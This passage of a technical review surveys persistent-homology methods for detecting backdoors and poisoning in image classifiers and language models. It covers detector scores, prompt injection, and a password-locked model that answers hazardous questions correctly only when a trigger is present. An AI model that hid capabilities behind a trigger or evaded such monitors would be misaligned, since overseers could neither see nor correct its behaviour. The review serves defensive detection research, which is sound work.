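| 6 and 9 | 509 | 2.7 |
| 4 and 9 | 2,396 | 6.6 |

The order is the same, but three pairs are weak evidence, and the scores come from convolutional networks instead of linear classifiers. Digits that look alike produce a complicated boundary and also lie close together, so the distance between the classes, which Suya and colleagues' ratios measure directly, could account for both columns.

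The method has a more basic limitation with backdoors, because it uses the labels that a model gives to ordinary test inputs. If a clean model and a backdoored one agree on all of those inputs, the method builds the same shape for both, so it gives them the same score. To find the difference, a defender would need samples from the part of input space that the trigger reaches.

### Removing islands during training

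In *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018) added a penalty to the training loss to try to prevent unnecessary islands. The boundary is where the classifier's score f(x) is zero, and the robustness of each of its components is the smallest change in f that would eliminate that component. The penalty is the sum of the squared robustness of all components except the most robust one.

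In one illustration, a few training samples create a small island of negative scores surrounded by positive ones. Its lowest score is −0.55, and the easiest path from it to the main negative region crosses a ridge where the score is 0.21. Training could remove the island by raising its scores by 0.55, or connect it to the main region by lowering the ridge by 0.21. The island's robustness is the smaller of these two changes, 0.21. A second island of similar size has a robustness of 0.83, so the penalty can distinguish between two components that look alike on a map.

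The easier option, lowering the ridge, is a problem if the island comes from poison. It joins the island to a larger region, which satisfies the penalty, but inputs on the island keep the adversary's label. The penalty also has no effect on a harmful region that was never separate.

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty with randomly changed labels, which are less harmful than labels chosen by an adversary. On a two-dimensional dataset with 20% of the training labels changed, the error was 19.4% with the penalty and 19.5% for a similar kernel classifier without it. Across four noise levels, the improvement never exceeded 0.3 percentage points. One method that penalises the boundary's geometry did much worse, with an error of 30.6% at the highest noise level. Chen and colleagues reported only error rates, so it is unclear whether wrong labels created islands or whether the penalty removed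 them.

*Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026), a survey of methods that optimise topological quantities, still cites this work as its reference for simplifying decision boundaries. It suggests that penalising features that capture only a few training points is likely to reduce overfitting. However, a poison that moves the whole boundary would not create such features.

### Boundaries fitted to corrupted data

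Neither Ramamurthy and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured the topology of a boundary before and after poisoning. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) comes closer. It takes flat slices through input space, each defined by three sampled inputs, and counts the connected regions in which a network gives the same label. The average count over 500 slices was higher for networks trained on corrupted data than for those trained on clean data.

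The island example would suggest this, but a slice can show more components than the full region has. For example, a slice through the two arms of a U-shaped region shows two pieces, although they connect outside the slice. The count could therefore rise because a boundary becomes more folded, even if no new island forms. Testing general corruption is also different from testing a few samples chosen to change one prediction.

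*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) describes 20 networks trained on images with the same 20% of labels wrong. As the networks fitted the wrong labels, their decision boundaries came to differ more from one another. The wrong labels evidently had a considerable effect on where the boundaries formed, but this measurement does not show whether a boundary gained a new component or an existing one moved.

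### How layers join separate groups

A network also changes the topology of the data as they pass through its layers. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, tracked this change across more than 10,000 experiments. They started with classes that had several components or interlocking loops, and measured each class's Betti numbers after every layer. In networks that classified almost perfectly, each class nearly always ended as one component without holes.

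The speed depended on the activation function, the operation that each neuron applies to its input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which can collapse separate groups into one point. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, gives every number a different output, so it preserves topology in exact arithmetic. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the topological changes in tanh networks to rounding.

They found the same pattern in images of handwritten zeros. These are the sums of β₀, β₁ and β₂ at one scale:

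| Activation | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 1 |
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 9 |

The starting sum of 525 for the images of handwritten zeros depends heavily on the scale. The same images have a sum of 6 at a larger scale and 1 at a still larger one.

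Naitzat and colleagues did not study poisoned data, but their results suggest what might happen to it inside a network. Poisoned samples may start as a separate component of the class whose label they carry. If the network learns to give them that label, its layers should tend to merge them with the rest of the class. Granziol's measurements in the last layer fit this. A search for an extra component, like a spectral test, may therefore work better in an earlier layer. Ordinary classes can also start as several components, so finding an extra one would not prove poisoning.

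## What topological measurements of poisoned networks have found

Topology can also describe a trained network, with neurons as the points instead of data samples. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* to compare clean networks with backdoored, or "Trojaned", ones. They expected a backdoor to link distant neurons, because neurons near the output have to respond when neurons near the input detect the trigger.

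### A graph of correlated neurons

The method has four steps:

1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record every neuron's activation on each input.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons, whether or not the network connects them directly.
3. Treat neurons as points and use 1 − correlation as the distance between them. This is 0 for neurons that always rise and fall together, 1 for unrelated neurons and 2 for exact opposites.
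4. Compute persistent homology from these distances. At each threshold t, join neurons that are at most t apart and fill in every triangle whose three edges are present.

A long-lived loop is a ring of neurons, each strongly correlated with its neighbours but not with the neurons across the ring.

Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean MNIST digits and 70 on digits with a backdoor, then ran clean and triggered images through all of them. The two groups of networks had similar accuracy on clean images. In the backdoored networks, components merged at lower thresholds on average, which means the neurons were more strongly correlated. The longest-lived loop also persisted over a wider range of thresholds. Both differences were significant at the 99% level in a t-test.

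The most persistent loops in backdoored networks often contained an edge between an early layer and a late one, which was rare in clean networks. Zheng and colleagues interpret these edges as shortcuts that let the trigger determine the answer. (A shortcut here is a path inside the network, not an easily learned feature of the data.) When they checked this on the 500 most persistent loops in each network, the longest edges crossed more layers on average in backdoored networks (p = 0.017).

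Only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly long edges in their top loops, so the shortcut interpretation may describe only a minority of the networks. Zheng and colleagues left the difference between these and the other 60 for later study. Many rings of neurons can also surround the same hole, and the program picks one, so the edges it finds depend partly on the algorithm. Even a strong correlation between an early neuron and a late one does not prove that one drives the other, since both may respond to the trigger by separate routes.

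### What the two theorems prove

Zheng and colleagues prove that a clean network and a backdoored one can have different persistence diagrams. In their example, inputs form four clusters at the corners of a square. Clean inputs occupy the two lower corners, which have different labels. The trigger moves an input straight up, and the adversary swaps the labels of the two upper corners.

Both networks have eight hidden neurons in two layers. In the clean network, four neurons fire on the right half of the square and the other four on the left half, so there are no loops. In the backdoored network, the first layer has one neuron for each half of the square (left, right, top and bottom), and the second layer has one for each corner. Each corner neuron has a correlation of 0.58 with the neurons for the two halves that contain its corner. These correlations link all eight neurons in a ring at t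 = 0.42. The loop disappears at t = 1.33, when the corner neurons connect to one another.

According to the theorem, the bottleneck distance between the two loop diagrams is at least 0.9. In this example, though, the loop has a lifetime of 0.91, and the clean network has no loop to pair it with. Under the usual definition, the distance is therefore half that lifetime, about 0.46. The diagrams still differ, but by less than the theorem's lower bound.

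The proof uses hand-set weights, so it doesn't show that training on poisoned data would produce them. The loop is also not specific to the backdoor. With a different last layer, the network could give one answer when either right-hand corner neuron fires and the other when neither does. It would then follow the clean rule even on triggered inputs, but its hidden neurons would form the same loop.

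The other theorem shows that, with enough independent inputs, the estimated diagram is close to the one that unlimited inputs would give. The number of inputs needed grows as 1/e², where e is the error allowed in the diagram, but only logarithmically with the number of neurons. If the constants that describe the size of the activations equal 1, the formula gives about 28,000 inputs for 1,500 neurons, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain a difference measured on that many inputs, but the theorem does not identify the cause.

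### Detection scores

A defender usually has no triggered images, so Zheng and colleagues created more inputs by changing individual pixels in a few clean images. They summarised each network's diagrams in 12 numbers and trained a small neural network to classify networks as clean or backdoored. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

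| Networks tested | Topological detector | Simple correlation statistics | Best of three earlier detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 on MNIST | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50 from a competition | 0.87 | not tested | 0.62 |
| DenseNet-121 from a competition | 0.69 | not tested | 0.63 |

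The competition was part of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors. Its poisoned training sets had triggers on 5% to 50% of the images, so these scores may not apply to attacks with very little poison. The detector was also much less accurate on the competition's DenseNet-121 networks, scoring 62%, while the best earlier method scored 63%.

The first four rows suggest that the loops contain information that simple correlation statistics miss. But the simple detector used only the correlation matrix's five largest singular values and the matrix's overall size after each of three cut-offs. Better statistics might have narrowed the gap.

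*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) found that simple linear classifiers applied to a network's weights could detect backdoors in vision, language and reinforcement-learning models, including those in the TrojAI competitions. The method needs enough representative networks to train on, and it may fail if a network has much more capacity than its task requires. Unless topological methods are tested on the same networks, we can't tell from these scores whether topology adds any information beyond the weights.

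The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the programme converged on two methods, analysing weights and reconstructing the trigger. Many of the programme's detectors worked well across different architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs and the accuracy of the networks. A topological detector could have the same weakness if ordinary training choices change the correlations between neurons.

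### Eight backdoors compared

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, applied the same method to a wider range of attacks. For each of eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained 70 ResNet-18 networks and averaged the lifetimes of the five most persistent loops. Clean networks averaged 0.099, with a standard deviation of 0.025.

The last column below is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network has a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. It follows from the reported averages and standard deviations if the values are normally distributed, and can be compared with the AUC scores above.

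| Attack and trigger | Attack success (%) | Average loop lifetime | Probability of exceeding a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, slight warping | 98.6 | 0.108 | 0.58 |
| Blended, a faint second image | 83.8 | 0.119 | 0.70 |
| PhysicalBA, a patch for physical settings | 96.6 | 0.127 | 0.77 |
| Refool, reflections | 96.7 | 0.138 | 0.80 |
| ISSBA, an invisible trigger that varies by image | 99.9 | 0.155 | 0.94 |
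| IAD, a trigger that depends on the input | 96.6 | 0.164 | 0.94 |
| BadNets, a small patch | 97.3 | 0.176 | 0.97 |
| Label-consistent, with correct labels | 99.8 | 0.195 | 0.99 |

Seven of the attacks left a clear difference in the average. For WaNet, the difference was small enough that chance could explain it (t ≈ 1.7), even though the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered image. Liu and colleagues also found that warped images stayed mixed with clean ones longer during training, so warping may disturb a network's internal structure less than a patch does.

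Differences in training settings may explain part of the pattern. Networks with the PhysicalBA, ISSBA and IAD backdoors classified clean test images with 93.5% to 94.4% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the clean networks. Poisoning is unlikely to have raised accuracy that much, so the training procedures probably differed. This explanation does not apply to the networks with the BadNets and label-consistent backdoors, which had the longest-lived loops and were about as accurate on clean images as the clean networks.

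### Unlearnable data and biased models

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that backdoors are one case of shortcut learning. If so, reliance on other easily learned features should leave a topological signature similar to that of a backdoor. They tested this on "unlearnable" data, meaning training sets perturbed like those of Yu and colleagues.

All six kinds of unlearnable data increased the average loop lifetime in ResNet-18, from 0.022 for clean training to between 0.028 and 0.044. In DenseNet-121, four of the six reduced it, from 0.0270 for clean training to between 0.0238 and 0.0251. A rule that treats long-lived loops as a sign of poisoning would therefore misclassify most of the poisoned DenseNet networks.

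The size of the change was more consistent than its direction. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured how far each network's whole diagram was from a clean one. They also repeated Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test of the features, which retrains only the last layer. In DenseNet-121, diagrams further from the clean one went with lower accuracy after this retraining:

| Training data for DenseNet-121 | Distance from a clean network's diagram | Accuracy with a new last layer (%) |
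|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.98 | 94.9 |
| Adversarial examples | 2.16 | 72.1 |
| Error-minimising noise | 2.61 | 54.3 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 4.69 | 43.3 |
| Autoregressive patterns | 4.75 | 32.6 |

The order was nearly the same in ResNet-18. This suggests that the diagrams reflect damage in the features, though the clean networks also had lower training accuracy, at 97.4% compared with 100% for the others.

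Dolatabadi and colleagues compared biased and debiased networks on photographs of celebrities. The biased networks, which used gender as a cue for attributes such as hair colour, had longer-lived loops for all ten attributes tested. For blonde hair, the average lifetime was 0.138 in biased networks and 0.088 in debiased ones. Nobody had poisoned these data, so an ordinary correlation in a dataset can also produce long-lived loops. This supports the shortcut account, but it means that long-lived loops alone can't identify poisoning.

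### Language-model activations

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Holes in Latent Space*) applied persistent homology to language models. In its main analysis, each point is a prompt instead of a neuron. The point's position is the model's representation of the prompt's last token in one layer, and distances between prompts are Euclidean.

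Most of the study concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Fay and colleagues call such prompts "poisoned", but nobody had altered the models' training data. They examined six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. For several layers of each model, they drew 64 batches of clean prompts and 64 of injected prompts, with 4,096 prompts per batch, and summarised each batch's diagrams in 41 numbers.

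In all six models, components merged at larger distances for injected prompts, so these prompts were more spread out. They usually formed fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. In layer 16 of Mistral 7B, for example, injected batches had about 155 fewer loops on average. But in the last layer of Phi-3-mini they had 136 more, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the number of loops neither rose nor fell consistently.

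A logistic regression on these summaries separated the two kinds of batch perfectly. Separating batches is easier than classifying single prompts, because averaging over thousands of prompts makes even a small shift visible. Many prompts must also have appeared in both training and test batches, since 64 batches need 262,144 prompts and the dataset had only about 62,000.

A standard linear classifier did about as well as the topological measurements. Applied to the raw activations of single prompts in Mistral 7B, it was 99.5% accurate in layer 1 and 100% accurate in the four later layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the prompts and present topology as a way to describe how the representations differ.

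Much of the difference is also in distances, which topology usually ignores. The most informative of the 41 numbers was the average distance at which components merge. Multiplying all activations by two would double this number without changing the shape of the data. However, rescaling cannot explain the change in the number of loops.

### A password as the trigger

Fay and colleagues also tested a backdoor introduced by training. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 questions about hazardous subjects, pairing each question with the correct answer when it included a password and a wrong answer when it didn't. The resulting models can still answer such questions correctly, but do so only when the prompt contains the password.

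These are the changes in the loops when the password is present:

| Layer | Llama 3 8B, distance at which loops form | Llama 3 8B, number of loops | Mistral 7B, distance at which loops form | Mistral 7B, number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +3 | −0.01 | +27 |
| 8 | −0.34 | +28 | −0.19 | +14 |
| 16 | −0.05 | +135 | +0.04 | +11 |
| 24 | −0.12 | +62 | +0.67 | −0.2 |
| 32 | −0.98 | +28 | +14.6 | +9 |

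In Llama 3, prompts without the password resemble injected prompts because they form fewer loops and form them at larger distances. In Mistral, the change in distance reverses from layer 16 onwards, so the claim that both kinds of attack share one signature holds only partly. The claim also depends on treating the locked state, in which the password is absent, as the adversarial one. The password is the trigger, and in Llama 3 the prompts with it formed more loops.

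The experiment has no control for the password itself. Adding a password changes the text, so even an ordinary model might represent prompts with and without it differently. Fay and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning a model on correct answers both with and without the password, then comparing its representations of the two kinds of prompt.

### Cost and adaptive attacks

Persistent homology takes a lot of computation because the number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times as many points produce about a thousand times as many triangles. Zheng and colleagues timed their method on samples of 1,496 neurons, which produce up to 558 million points, edges and triangles. The main calculation took an average of 28 seconds on one processor core of a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. Fay and colleagues needed about 37 seconds per batch on a GPU, or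 about 50 minutes for five layers of one model on four GPUs.

For a detector like Zheng and colleagues', training the example networks may take more computation than measuring the networks' topology. They built benchmarks of 120 to 140 networks each and used 80% of these networks to train the detector.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Dolatabadi and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which an adversary designs to evade a known defence. Fay and colleagues analysed injected prompts from a public competition, some of which contestants had designed to evade a different activation-based detector, not a topological one. In layer 16 of Mistral 7B, these prompts formed 4 loops, compared with 12 for clean prompts. But the clean diagram had 64 components and the injected-prompt diagram had 50, which suggests that the numbers of prompts were unequal. Świder found that in image networks the number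 of loops depends strongly on the number of points, especially in late layers, so part of the drop may come from the sample size.

*TED-LaST* (2025) addresses adaptive data poisoning, but it uses "topological" in a different sense. To detect triggered inputs, it tracks how the representation of a single input changes from layer to layer, and *TED++* (2025) builds on the same idea. Neither result shows whether an adversary could poison a network without creating long-lived loops between its neurons.

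### Cause or trace

If long-lived loops help to produce a backdoor, they should appear by the time it starts to work. Zheng et al. and Dolatabadi et al. measured only finished networks, so their results can't show which came first. Measuring both loops and attack success at intervals during training could show this. Granziol made this comparison for a different sign of a backdoor, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, and found that the attack began to work before this sign appeared.

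Removing the loops would be a stronger test. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their method might help remove a backdoor, and Dolatabadi and colleagues propose a training penalty based on topology, but neither group tried this. The result could also be hard to interpret, since switching off the neurons in a loop might disable the backdoor just because some of them detect the trigger. A fair test would have to break the loop without changing any neuron's response to the trigger, which is difficult because the loop is only a summary of those responses.

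Existing comparisons suggest that loops are a trace of a backdoor rather than its mechanism. WaNet produces a working backdoor with almost no change in the loops, so long-lived loops do not seem necessary for one. They are not sufficient either, because biased networks have them without a backdoor. Loops could still reflect part of the mechanism in attacks such as BadNets, where the loop signature is strong.

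The signature separates poisoning from some other changes better than from others. Differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain the strongest results, because each group contained 70 separately trained networks. Differences in architecture are a bigger problem, because unlearnable data mostly had opposite effects on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change topology. Świder compared ResNet-50 networks with random weights, weights trained on ImageNet, and the ImageNet weights after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. The diagrams of the original and fine-tuned networks were similar in early layers but formed increasingly separate groups in the middle and later ones. A vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, showed much the same pattern. Each point in these tests represented an image, just as each point represented a prompt in the work of Fay and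 colleagues. A difference between a language model's diagrams before and after fine-tuning would therefore not by itself be evidence of poisoning.
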